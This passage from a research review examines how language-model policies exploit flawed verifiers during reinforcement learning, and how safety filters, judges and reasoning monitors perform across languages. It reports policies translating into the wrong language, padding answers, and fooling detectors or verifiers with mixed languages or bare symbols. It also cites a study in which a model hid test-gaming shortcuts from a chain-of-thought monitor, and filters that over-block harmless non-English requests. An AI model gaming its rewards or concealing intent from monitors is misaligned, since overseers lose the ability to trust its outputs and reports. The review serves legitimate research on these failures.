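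The switch to English did not require a faulty verifier, because English reasoning produced more correct answers and so earned more reward. Harder problems made the switch more likely. Qwen2.5 1.5B still wrote 94% of its words in Korean after training on easy Korean problems, but only 14.5% when the training included harder ones.

A verifier's false rejections can also push a policy out of English. When Egashira and colleagues used a verifier that rejected every answer it identified as English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. The other model, OLMo, inserted repeated English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Qwen's switch avoided false rejections, so it is not direct evidence that a policy will switch to a language where the supervisor accepts more errors.

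Developers can discourage a model from switching languages by adding a reward for staying in the requested one. In *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language*, this reward kept Llama's reasoning almost entirely in Ukrainian, with a modest loss of accuracy. The effect may not extend to other languages. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) reports that models rewarded for reasoning in the language of the request did so consistently in the languages they had trained on, but sometimes switched in others.

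## Training runs that exploited a gap in supervision

A run shows *exploitation* if the policy produced more of some bad output because its supervisor rewarded that output. It also shows *displacement* if the bad output grew mainly where supervision is weaker. Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation only after teaching their policy the patterns that fool a judge, but in most of the runs below, the policy found a flaw in its supervision without such help.

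### A translation reward that ignored the language

The closest case for languages comes from machine translation. In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) wanted to improve translation into languages with few human translations to learn from. They took their reward from MetricX, a *quality-estimation model*, which takes a source sentence and a translation and predicts how experts would rate the translation. It needs no human translation for comparison, so they could train on ordinary news text. MetricX scores range from −25 (worst) to 0 (best).

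Liu and colleagues used GRPO to train LLaMAX3 8B, a model that translates between about 100 languages. They trained it on 250 sentences in each of 1,016 language directions (English to Swahili and Swahili to English count as two), choosing directions in which the model's translations were neither hopeless nor already good. The model wrote eight translations of each sentence, and in the first version of the experiment, MetricX alone scored them.

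Before training, 7.67% of the policy's translations were in the wrong language. Afterwards 92.43% were.

MetricX receives the source sentence and the translation but not the requested language, so it scores a good Japanese translation as highly as a good Chinese one. In one example, the user asked for a Chinese translation of an English sentence about the doorbell company Ring. A Chinese version that garbled the story scored −3.70, a Japanese translation scored −3.59, and an English paraphrase scored −0.66. GRPO would therefore have strongly favoured the English paraphrase over the other two.

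Liu and colleagues do not break the failed run down by language direction, but their total is consistent with a policy that always wrote English. They tested translation into and out of seven languages, including English and Swahili, with 101 partner languages each, for a total of 1,414 tests. English is the target in 107 of these, or 7.57%, so a policy that always wrote English would use the wrong language in 92.43% of the tests, which is exactly the reported figure. Always writing one of the other six languages would give the same total, so this doesn't prove that the policy switched to English. But its translations also shrank from 83 tokens to 40 on average, which fits English because English text takes fewer tokens than most other languages. If the policy did switch to English, a flaw that applied equally to every language harmed all of them except English.

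The quality-estimation models had other blind spots, and Liu and colleagues saw policies use several of them during training:

- The policy paraphrased the source sentence in its own language, as in the Ring example.
- It added content. MetricX gave −3.11 to a Spanish translation with an invented sentence about antibiotics.
- It left content out.
- It wrote its translation twice. MetricX can also compare a translation with a human one placed after it, and it mistook the second copy for the human translation. A very small policy, Qwen2.5 0.5B, did this in every answer, but larger ones did not.

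The repaired method, which they call WALAR, adds two checks. A language-identification program, GlotLID, detects the language of the translation, and a wrong language earns −25, the lowest possible score. The second check, *word alignment*, pairs words in the source with words of similar meaning in the translation. If the source has $m$ words, the translation has $n$ and there are $a$ pairs, the alignment score is

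$$F = \frac{2a}{m + n}$$

and a translation in the right language earns its MetricX score plus $20F$. Suppose a ten-word sentence has a ten-word translation with eight pairs. The score $F$ is 0.8, for a bonus of 16. If the policy pads the translation to 16 words without adding pairs, $F$ falls to 0.62 and the bonus to 12.3. The loss of 3.7 points is larger than any difference between the three MetricX scores in the Ring example.

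The table shows what each check contributed. The last row measures how much translations into the seven main languages overlap with human translations, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| | Before training | MetricX alone | With language check | With both checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong language | 7.67% | 92.43% | 3.96% | 4.44% |
| Average length in tokens (human translations: 62) | 83 | 40 | 79 | 65 |
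| Overlap with human translations | 18.8 | 3.3 | 13.7 | 20.9 |

Training with the language check alone got the model to write in the right language, but its translations overlapped less with human ones than before training. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to added content. That cannot fully explain it, since the original model wrote slightly longer translations and still scored higher. Training with word alignment brought the translations close to the length of human ones and raised the overlap above its starting level.

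Results for each translation direction are available only for the original and repaired policies. The original policy used the wrong language in 0.3% of translations into English and 16.7% of those into Swahili. After the repair, almost all translations into Swahili were in Swahili. These figures come from GlotLID, which was also part of the reward, so a policy that had learned to exploit its errors would also appear repaired. This is unlikely because native speakers preferred the repaired policy's translations from English into Kannada in 51% of comparisons and called 39% a tie.

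The failed run is a clear case of exploitation, because the language check was the only difference between it and a run in which wrong-language output fell. It does not show displacement towards weakly supervised languages, because MetricX did not account for the requested language in any translation direction, which is a different flaw from scoring Swahili less accurately than English. A test of displacement would have to keep the policy writing in Swahili and count the mistranslations that the reward failed to penalize.

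### Passing a language detector

A model can also learn to exploit gaps in a language check. Word alignment gives high scores to words copied from the source, and in early tests Liu and colleagues found that GlotLID, a language identification model, often missed the resulting mixture of languages. They added a second program that finds and masks passages in another language.

*Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, July 2026) describes what can happen with a coarser check. The researchers trained Qwen3 models to reason about mathematics in French, Portuguese, Japanese, Korean and Thai. For comparison, they retrained the models with an earlier method, M-Thinker. Its rewards include a language detector's result for the response as a whole and a score from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3, for how well the reasoning aligns with reasoning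 in English.

The M-Thinker model correctly answered a probability question asked in Thai, but it mixed Thai with English and Chinese throughout its reasoning, often within a sentence. The language detector still classified the text as Thai with a probability of more than 99.9999%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model used its stronger English and Chinese reasoning to score well with the judge and inserted enough Thai to pass the detector.

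They also measured how many answers were correct and had at least 90% of their reasoning steps in the requested language. The results for the 4-billion-parameter models were as follows (%):

| Reward | Thai, correct | Thai, correct and in Thai | French, correct | French, correct and in French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer only | 31.5 | 0.0 | 33.7 | 0.0 |
| Plus whole-response language check | 27.8 | 26.6 | 29.3 | 14.6 |
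| Plus language check and judge (M-Thinker) | 35.1 | 26.1 | 36.5 | 10.1 |
| Plus step-by-step language check | 31.1 | 30.8 | 36.0 | 35.1 |

About a quarter of M-Thinker's correct Thai answers failed the stricter language test, compared with 4% for the model trained with the language check but no judge. This supports the idea that the judge's reward encouraged M-Thinker to fool the detector. In French, though, half of the correct answers failed even without the judge, so the judge is not the only cause.

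Wang and colleagues propose the step-by-step check in the last row. It calculates the share of reasoning steps in the requested language, leaving out steps that contain only formulas. If a response has six steps in Thai, two in English and two with only formulas, the share is 6/8, or 75%. A correct answer earns a small bonus when this share reaches a threshold, which rises from 10% to 95% during training. A policy could still pass the check by putting its English into one very long step. Wang and colleagues looked for this and found mixed languages in at most 1.6% of the longest steps.

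The Thai response shows that a policy's output could fool the detector, but the study does not report how often this happened. The link to the judge's reward is a correlation between two training methods, supported by examples. The reasoning drifted towards English and Chinese, which the models handle best, rather than towards weakly supervised languages.

### Rubrics in medicine and science

Unlike a response in the wrong language, bad medical advice can't be detected with a simple program. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies to answer open-ended questions in medicine and science, using a verifier's rubric score as the reward. They trained Qwen2.5 7B twice in each subject, once with a weak verifier (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B), and kept all other settings the same.

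A panel of three leading models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, graded the same answers with the same rubrics but had no influence on training. Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training verifier had newly marked as met and calculated the weighted share that all three panel models rejected. The table compares this share with the verifier's error rate on the original policy's answers, which is the share of all the verifier's judgments that credited a criterion most of the panel rejected.

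| Subject | Verifier | Wrong credits before training | New credits that the whole panel rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Weak | 10.3% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Medicine | Strong | 4.8% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Science | Weak | 19.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science | Strong | 5.5% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The weak verifier's score rose sharply in both subjects, while the panel's score rose much less and then levelled off. By the end of the medical run with the weak verifier, the panel rejected nearly two thirds of the apparent new progress as false. With the strong verifier, the two scores stayed close together. The problem also occurred in larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, where the rejected share in medicine again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

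HealthBench, a separate medical test with rubrics written by doctors, supports the panel's verdict. The policy trained with the weak verifier reached its best score, 0.293, at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The policy trained with the strong verifier was still improving at the end, when it scored 0.316.

The weak verifier initially made errors about twice as often in science as in medicine, and false credits made up a larger share of new credits in science from the start. But that share grew more in medicine, by 26 percentage points, compared with 12 in science. So the verifier's initial error rate did not indicate where training would increase the share most.

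Most false credits came from ordinary misreadings, not strange strings of symbols. The researchers used GPT-5.4 to help sort 53,447 of them into three groups of roughly equal size. In the first, the verifier accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion. For example, it might accept an answer that mentioned only an ambulance when the criterion required recommending both an ambulance and aspirin. In the second, it treated an unstated point as if the answer had made it. In the third, it accepted a statement on the same topic in place of the exact claim. The proportions barely changed during training or between verifiers, although the weak verifier made about seven times as many errors.

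The comparison between verifiers is good evidence of exploitation, though Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setup only once and the panel can make mistakes too. The comparison does not show that errors spread between medicine and science, because they trained each policy on only one subject.

A stronger verifier did not make up for what the rubrics left out. In the medical run with the strong verifier, the panel preferred the trained policy's answer on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original policy's answer on 78.4% when it did not. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

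About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% rewarded avoiding something, such as a false claim. The policy learned to write longer answers with more claims, and the number of incorrect claims rose too. This looks like the school example from Holmstrom and Milgrom, except that factual correctness got worse, whereas neglect would have left it unchanged. The decline fits displacement from well-measured qualities to poorly measured ones, but the evidence is a correlation. A direct test would be to add more criteria that penalise errors and check whether the decline disappears.

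Calling three leading models to check every criterion is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign in the policy itself. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, had it write answers, and measured how probable those answers were with and without the rubric:

$$\Delta = \text{average of } \left[\log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}) - \log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{question, rubric})\right]$$

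The average is per token. If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.5 with the rubric and 0.4 without it, the token contributes −0.22. A value near zero means that the policy already writes much as it would with the rubric. In all four runs, $\Delta$ followed the panel's score closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. With the weak verifier, $\Delta$ stopped improving midway through training, while the verifier's own score kept rising. A developer could use this to decide when to stop training, but not to identify which answers are wrong.

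### Runs with an exactly known score

In most subjects, researchers can only estimate the true quality of an answer. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar V, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task in which a program can calculate that quality. An access-control system allows or blocks a request based on ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested. The model being trained must say whether the system allows the request and which features explain the decision.

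There are 124,416 possible combinations of features, so a program can find every minimal set of features that determines the decision. For example, if the system blocks all guests from deleting files, "guest" and "delete" are enough, and the other eight features are irrelevant. The true score (F1) combines *precision*, the share of cited features that matter, with *recall*, the share of a sufficient set that the explanation cites. An explanation that cites three relevant features and five irrelevant ones has a precision of 3/8, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.55.

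The researchers then trained a 4-billion-parameter policy for 150 steps with various faulty verifiers. The *sufficiency* verifier checked only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision, so it did not penalize irrelevant ones. Another verifier measured only recall. The *outcome-only* verifier checked only the decision, not the explanation. The policy had a true score of 0.731 before training. Where there were two runs, the table gives both scores.

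| Training verifier | True score after training | Steps with no training signal |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 | 11, 24 of 150 |
| Language-model judge (Claude Haiku) | 0.865 | 26 of 150 |
| Outcome only | 0.714 | 137 of 150 |
| Recall only | 0.692 | 75 of 150 |
| Random errors in 15% of features | 0.678, 0.648 | 0 of 150 |
| Sufficiency | 0.667, 0.639 | 68, 51 of 150 |

In the first sufficiency run, the verifier's score reached 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667. The policy had learned to pad its explanations. The average number of features it cited rose from 6.0 to 7.5, and one explanation from late in the run cited eight features when only three mattered.

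The outcome-only run is an example of neglect. Nearly every answer soon contained the right decision, so the policy learned almost nothing more. Its final true score was only 0.047 higher than the sufficiency run's, but the number of cited features fell from 6.2 to 4.6. One could not tell from the final scores alone which policy had learned to pad its explanations.

Before training, the researchers measured each verifier's *selection error*, the chance that it prefers the worse of two explanations. They also noted whether it tended to score explanations too high or too low. In the original set of runs, the loss of true score compared with exact supervision was roughly

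$$\text{loss} \approx \beta \times s \times u$$

where $s$ is the selection error and $u$ is the share of training steps that produced any signal. The constant $\beta$ was 1.81 for verifiers that scored too high and 0.77 for those that scored too low. With a selection error of 0.2 and a signal in half of the steps, the expected loss is 0.18 for a generous verifier and 0.08 for a strict one. A supervisor that accepts too much would therefore do more damage than one that rejects too much, even if both rank answers equally badly.

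In ten further runs with other software settings and models, the true score was always lower with the sufficiency verifier than with exact supervision, but only by 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 originally. The researchers tested several explanations for the smaller effect, and none accounted for it. In a second set of runs, generous verifiers again did more damage, though how much more was very uncertain.

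An overall score can also hide the problem. On real access-control policies that the model had not seen, the padded explanations tied for the lowest precision, 0.702, but had the highest combined score of any version because citing nearly everything gave them a recall of 0.965.

This is the most direct evidence of exploitation among these cases, because the program has access to the true score of each answer and the exact verifier provides a control. It covers only a narrow task and a small policy, and it does not compare languages or subjects.

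### Single symbols accepted as mathematics

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tried to make a verifier more accurate in the mathematics training runs reported in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, but this made it easier to exploit. Rule-based verifiers almost never accepted a wrong answer but often rejected right ones. One popular rule rejected about 12% of right answers in a hard mathematics dataset and 53% in a general science dataset. Huang and colleagues therefore had a small language model recheck every answer the rule rejected.

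This worked well with an ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. The policy, Qwen2.5 7B, averaged 57.3% on six mathematics tests, compared with 55.0% when trained with the rule alone. The researchers then trained the small model to verify answers. On a fixed set of answers that the rule had rejected, it recognised 62% of the right answers, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were right, up from 68%.

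In training, however, the reward from this improved verifier jumped after about 450 steps. Huang and colleagues also had GPT-4o grade samples of the policy's answers, and those scores fell steeply. The policy had begun to answer with a single symbol such as "{" or with long strings of gibberish, and the verifier accepted both.

The table gives the best score from each run, so it understates how far the exploiting policies eventually fell. The first two columns are averages over mathematics tests, and the last is a science test on which the policy scored 36.4% before training (all figures %):

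| Second opinion | First mathematics collection | Second mathematics collection | General science |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (rule only) | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| Newly trained verifier | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |
| general-verifier | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |

The newly trained verifier's reward diverged from GPT-4o's scores in all three collections, after about 450 and 400 steps in the two mathematics collections but after only 200 in the science one. Exploitation may start sooner in subjects with more varied answers, though one run per collection is weak evidence. general-verifier gave good results here, as it had on the numerical problems that Aggarwal and colleagues used.

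Huang and colleagues also tested the verifiers directly with 13 kinds of deceptive answer. Bare symbols fooled the newly trained verifier 29.5% of the time, up from 23.6% before its extra training. The policy did not exploit the flaw in the earlier version, and the researchers suspect the policy was too weak to discover it. That would fit the finding on exposure.

The verifier xVerify gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning first, and bare symbols fooled it only 0.2% of the time. When it supplied the second opinion in training, its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout. Huang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning gives a deceptive answer more chances to mislead the verifier. But Lee and colleagues found that outcome reward models that wrote an assessment gave the most consistent gains outside mathematics, which makes it harder to choose a verifier.

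These runs show exploitation, with the other verifiers serving as controls on the same questions. The runs do not show displacement between mathematics and science, because the policies trained on the two subjects separately.

### A penalty that moved shortcuts out of sight

Penalties can also cause displacement. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, studied a reasoning model that took shortcuts in coding tasks, such as making tests pass without solving the problem. The model often stated its intention in its written reasoning. When the researchers penalised such statements, the model learned to hide its intention but kept taking shortcuts. They recommend against putting strong training pressure on written reasoning.

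This case is the closest of these to displacement. The penalty applied only to shortcuts the model wrote about, and the model learned to take them without saying so. A developer who monitored only the written reasoning would have seen an improvement. But the shift was between what the model writes and what it does, not between languages or subjects. The case makes it more plausible that penalising unsafe answers in English could leave unsafe answers in Swahili as common as before, or make them more common, but only measurements in both languages can show whether that happens.

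## Unsafe answers and safety filters across languages

An unsafe answer reaches a user only if the policy writes it and the safety filter passes it. Suppose a policy answers 2% of harmful English requests unsafely and the filter misses 10% of those answers, so 0.2% get through. If the rates in Swahili are 10% and 40%, then 4% get through. That is 20 times as many, because the policy's rate is five times as high and the filter's is four times as high. The policy and the filter may also misread the same Swahili word, in which case more would get through than multiplying the two rates suggests.

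Safeguards have been weaker in some languages than in English, according to *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Finding out why requires measuring filters and policies separately.

### Filters that read local rules

In *UbuntuGuard*, Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026) tested filters in ten African languages. They started from questions that health workers, teachers, lawyers and other experts in six African countries had written to expose unsafe behaviour. For each question, GPT-5 wrote five to eight rules on how a chatbot should respond in the expert's country. Other models then wrote one dialogue in which the chatbot followed the rules and one in which it broke them. The researchers translated the rules and dialogues into the African languages with Google Translate, and the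 filter had to classify whether the chatbot had broken a rule.

The table gives F1 scores out of 100. The last two models are general language models prompted to act as filters.

| Model | All in English | English rules, African dialogue | Both in the African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeMoGuard 8B | 36.9 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| CultureGuard 8B | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
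| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| Qwen 32B | 98.6 | 80.9 | 73.3 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |

Probably about half of the dialogues are violations, so a filter that flagged every dialogue would score about 67. By that standard, several of these filters are of little use in African languages. NeMoGuard's score implies that it caught fewer than one violation in a hundred, unless its flags were less accurate than guessing. The first three filters can apply only a fixed set of rules, which helps explain why NeMoGuard and PolyGuard did badly even in English.

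Keeping the rules in English is an easy partial remedy. Eleven of the 15 models did better with English rules, and the larger gpt-oss-safeguard gained 30 points. But DeepSeek still scored 15 points lower than when the dialogue was also in English.

When everything was in the local language, the models misclassified 24% of dialogues in Swahili, 32% in Zulu and 44% in Nyanja, a language of Malawi. The Nyanja figure comes from only 39 test items. Translation errors probably explain some of the lost accuracy. Abdullahi and colleagues discarded items with a low automatic quality score, but they set the threshold with one native speaker in each of only four languages.

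### Missed harm and over-blocking

F1 hides which kind of error a filter makes. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports the two kinds separately for a pair of small open filters that check users' requests before a policy answers them. In the table, "blocked" is the share of harmless requests that the filter blocked (its false-rejection rate) and "missed" is the share of harmful requests that it passed (its false-acceptance rate), both in %:

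| Language group | Blocked, 0.8B model | Missed, 0.8B model | Blocked, 4B model | Missed, 4B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1 | 0.3 | 16.1 | 0.3 |
| European and Hebrew | 16.2 | 1.0 | 12.7 | 1.3 |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 22.5 | 1.4 | 17.6 | 1.9 |
| Arabic script | 22.9 | 2.0 | 17.8 | 2.6 |
| Indian | 68.5 | 5.8 | 60.7 | 9.3 |
| Southeast Asian | 62.7 | 8.7 | 52.6 | 12.0 |

The smaller filter missed harmful requests about 20 times as often in the Indian group as in English, but over-blocking affects far more users, because the filter would block two out of three people who ask harmless questions. The larger filter blocked fewer harmless requests than the smaller one in every group, but it also missed more harmful requests outside English.

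The two worst rows probably describe only Hindi and Thai, because the overall averages in *HaloGuard 1.0* match those of a 17-language test with only one Indian and one Southeast Asian language. The filter's training data also covered seven African languages, including Swahili, but the paper gives no error rates for them.

*HaloGuard 1.0* attributes the poor results to a shortage of harmful examples, which made up 28.7% of the training data in the Indian group and 30.1% in the Southeast Asian group, compared with 45.4% in English. This explanation does not fit the report's other figures, because the share was even lower in the European group (26.7%) and the Chinese, Japanese and Korean group (25.4%), where the filter did much better.

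An early version of the filter provides clearer evidence that training data matter. Its developers had translated only harmful requests, so the filter learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of danger. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with high confidence. For each harmful request, the developers then also translated a harmless one on the same topic, which reduced the problem.

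The developers also used a language model to check whether each harmful request translated for the training data had kept its meaning. In a trial, it rejected 29 of 30 Amharic translations that manual review found accurate. The developers turned this check off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba. With the check on, the filter would have had almost no harmful Amharic examples to learn from.

### Training on 13 languages to serve 100

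Bansal and Mishra (2025), in *CREST*, tried to avoid collecting safety data in every language. They started from XLM-R, a model that represents text in 100 languages as lists of numbers, and proceeded as follows:

1. They translated a set of harmful requests into all 100 languages and averaged XLM-R's representations for each language.
2. A clustering program sorted the languages into eight groups with similar averages.
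3. They chose one or two languages with plenty of data from each group, 13 in all. These include English, Hindi, Chinese, Arabic and Swahili.
4. They translated about 30,000 examples labelled safe or unsafe into those languages and trained XLM-R to predict the labels.

The larger version of the filter has only about half a billion parameters. Averaged over six tests, its F1 score was 86.3 in English and between 82.6 (Icelandic) and 86.3 (Javanese) in 11 languages it was not trained on. It scored 83.9 in Hausa.

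Some of these tests, such as HarmBench, contain only harmful requests, so a filter that flagged everything would get a perfect score. JBB-Behaviors is more informative because it has equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests. On that test, the filter scored 78.1 in English and between 68.6 (Thai) and 77.9 (Galician) in the unseen languages. Flagging every request would score about 67, so the filter did barely better than that in Thai.

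Labelled data in the target language made surprisingly little difference. A version trained only on Hindi scored 83.9 in Assamese and 86.1 in Sindhi, both related to Hindi, while versions trained on those languages scored 84.7 and 85.6. The choice of training language mattered more when it was distant from the target languages. On a group of Indian languages, a version trained on Hindi scored 86.3 and one trained on Chinese scored 82.7.

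All of the non-English training data and most of the non-English test data were machine translations, so the filter may handle translated English better than natural speech. On Cultural Kaleidoscope, a test built around local cultural norms, the larger version scored only 56.8.

### How strongly a policy prefers the safe answer

A policy can know in English that it should refuse a request and still answer the same request in Swahili. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, measured this with the *reward gap*, which compares how probable the policy finds a safe answer and an unsafe one:

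$$\text{gap} = \frac{\log p(\text{safe answer})}{\text{its length in tokens}} - \frac{\log p(\text{unsafe answer})}{\text{its length in tokens}}$$

At a gap of 1.58, the tokens of the safe answer are, on average, about 4.9 times as probable under the policy as those of the unsafe one. At a gap of 0.05, they are only 5% more probable.

The researchers translated 100 English safety questions, each with a safe and an unsafe answer, into five languages. They calculated the average gap for three models and also recorded how often each model answered the questions unsafely:

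| Language | Llama 3.1 8B: gap | Unsafe | Gemma 2 9B: gap | Unsafe | Qwen2.5 7B: gap | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.58 | 9% | 2.32 | 0% | 1.87 | 13% |
| Chinese | 0.36 | 22% | 0.69 | 9% | 1.81 | 9% |
| Korean | 0.29 | 50% | 0.44 | 14% | 0.69 | 21% |
| Arabic | 0.60 | 15% | 0.76 | 4% | 0.78 | 20% |
| Bengali | 0.04 | 55% | 0.42 | 24% | 0.14 | 69% |
| Swahili | 0.05 | 57% | 0.41 | 26% | 0.20 | 98% |

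Within each model, a smaller gap mostly goes with more unsafe answers. The Swahili percentages may overstate the danger, though. In the study's main tests, GPT-4o graded the answers and counted only a relevant refusal as safe, so a confused or off-topic answer counted as unsafe. If the same rule applied here, some of the answers in Qwen's 98% could reflect poor Swahili rather than harmful content.

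The training method, MPO, uses the policy's English behaviour as the standard for other languages. For each translated pair, it minimises

$$(\beta \times \text{gap in Swahili} - \text{original gap in English})^2$$

where $\beta$ is a scaling constant. If the English gap for a question is 2 and the scaled Swahili gap is 0.1, training raises the probability of the safe Swahili answer and lowers that of the unsafe one. A second term keeps the model's internal representation of English requests close to the original.

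Zhao and colleagues trained Llama on 100 preference pairs in each of seven languages. They used the same data to compare MPO with DPO, a standard method that trains a model directly on such pairs. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers on MultiJail, a separate set of harmful requests. For the last row, they used the original model's weak Swahili gap as the target instead of the English gap.

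| Training | English | Chinese | Korean | Arabic | Bengali | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.6 | 20.3 | 52.4 | 16.8 | 49.5 | 37.8 |
| DPO | 6.4 | 3.2 | 15.9 | 2.5 | 22.9 | 37.1 |
| MPO, English target | 2.2 | 1.0 | 4.8 | 1.9 | 12.4 | 10.8 |
| MPO, Swahili target | 20.6 | 30.2 | 54.0 | 26.4 | 54.0 | 81.9 |

DPO helped in five languages but hardly changed the Swahili result, whereas MPO cut unsafe Swahili answers by more than two thirds. General ability stayed about the same. Using the Swahili target more than doubled the share of unsafe Swahili answers, even though the training pairs were the same.

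### When human annotators checked the answers

The figures for MPO depend on an automated judge, and such judges can be inconsistent across languages. In a joint testing exercise by AI safety institutes and other government bodies, people who knew the languages checked the answers. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in ten languages. The requests covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to override a model's instructions.

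Human annotators found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable on average and 73.7% of the other's. Answers in other languages were usually slightly worse than those in English, but within about 10 to 15%. On privacy, the English answers were worse, by up to 14%. The two models differed by as much as 31 percentage points in Swahili, so the choice of model can matter more than the choice of language. The gaps between languages are far smaller than those Zhao and colleagues found, perhaps because the models were larger and the test included harmless requests.

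A language model also judged every answer. It disagreed with the human annotators on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. Disagreement was 5% or less in the other four languages, including Swahili, so the disagreement rate did not simply follow the amount of data available in each language. Most languages had few annotators, who sometimes changed their judgments on a second reading.

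The most common disagreement involved answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful help. One user asked whether they could run a DNA test on a named person's hair. The policy explained what the test would need and recommended legal advice. The judge accepted the answer because of the warning, but the human annotator rejected it because the details encouraged the test.

A follow-up exercise tested models acting as agents on tasks involving fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, report that one judge disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and another on 23% to 41%. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. Annotators could see the judges' verdicts, which may have made them agree more often. Both judges were usually more lenient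 than people, but stricter in Mandarin.

Agreement was higher in *IndicSafe* (2026), a test of model safety in South Asian languages. Eighteen bilingual annotators checked 3,000 answers that GPT-4o had labelled safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous. The average kappa between GPT-4o and the annotators across languages was 0.63, which is well above chance, but they still disagreed on many answers.

If a judge is more lenient in Swahili than in English, a developer who relies on it will underestimate the safety gap.

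### Overseers who read a model's reasoning

Some overseers, human or automated, read a model's written reasoning to look for signs of bad intent. A search of recent papers found no direct test of whether these overseers do worse outside English. Related evidence covers which languages models reason in and how well they reason in them.

Models often reason in English whatever the user's language. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026) examined open models from Alibaba, OpenAI and NVIDIA. Before further training, none of 1,000 reasoning texts was in Greek, even when the question was. After training on about 118,000 Greek examples, the models reasoned in the language of the question about 98% of the time, with little change in accuracy. Later training that rewarded only correct answers did not change the language of their reasoning, unlike the Ukrainian training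 that shifted Llama's reasoning into English.

Reasoning in English may help an automated overseer that reads English best, but a Greek speaker who doesn't read English cannot check it. A model's English reasoning about a Swahili request may also rest on a misreading that only a Swahili speaker would notice.

Requiring a model to reason in the user's language can make its reasoning worse. Barua, Eisape and colleagues (2025), in *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages*, gave models mathematics problems in nine languages other than English and had them reason in English or in the language of the problem. A model built on Qwen3 8B solved 71.4% of Swahili problems when it reasoned in English and 21.2% when it reasoned in Swahili. For French problems, the difference was 5 points.

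Reasoning is also less informative to an overseer if the model doesn't use it to reach its answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cut models' reasoning short or inserted errors, then checked whether the final answers changed. Models relied on their reasoning more in some languages than in others, so even an overseer who understood every word of it could learn less about the answer in some languages.

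Researchers could test overseers directly by planting the same known misbehaviour in matched English and Swahili reasoning texts, then comparing how often the overseer catches it in each language. The Swahili texts would have to include reasoning originally written in Swahili, since text translated from English might be easier for the overseer to follow.

### Three explanations for the safety gap

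A policy may behave less safely in Swahili because its training included too little Swahili text or too few Swahili safety examples. It may instead handle Swahili well enough but fail to apply what it learned about safety in English. Both are forms of neglect, whereas under displacement, training itself makes the policy's Swahili behaviour worse.

Missing data clearly matters for some filters, as HaloGuard's reaction to harmless Chinese showed. According to Abdullahi and colleagues, none of the models in *UbuntuGuard* had trained on African-language dialogues with matching rules. But a shortage of safety examples does not explain the whole gap. CREST did nearly as well in Assamese and Sindhi without labelled examples in those languages. Zhao and colleagues found that adding more translated preference pairs soon stopped helping, and that too many made some methods worse.

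Failed transfer explains the reward gaps better. Llama strongly preferred the safe answer in English but had almost no preference between translations of the same answers in Swahili. MPO carried over much of the English preference with only 100 pairs per language, so Llama's Swahili must already have been good enough for the preference to transfer. Poor translations could explain part of the original difference, since a model may assign a low probability to a garbled safe answer, but probably not all of it, because MPO achieved its improvement using machine-translated pairs.

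The evidence for displacement is weak. Zhao and colleagues compared MPO with nine other training methods, and on MultiJail five of these made Llama safer in English but less safe in Swahili, as displacement would. One of them, KTO, reduced unsafe answers from 14.6% to 4.8% in English but increased them from 37.8% to 42.9% in Swahili. On a second set of harmful requests, however, four of the five methods reduced unsafe Swahili answers, including KTO, which cut them from 48.6% to 22.8%. A real shift towards unsafe answers in Swahili should have appeared in both tests.

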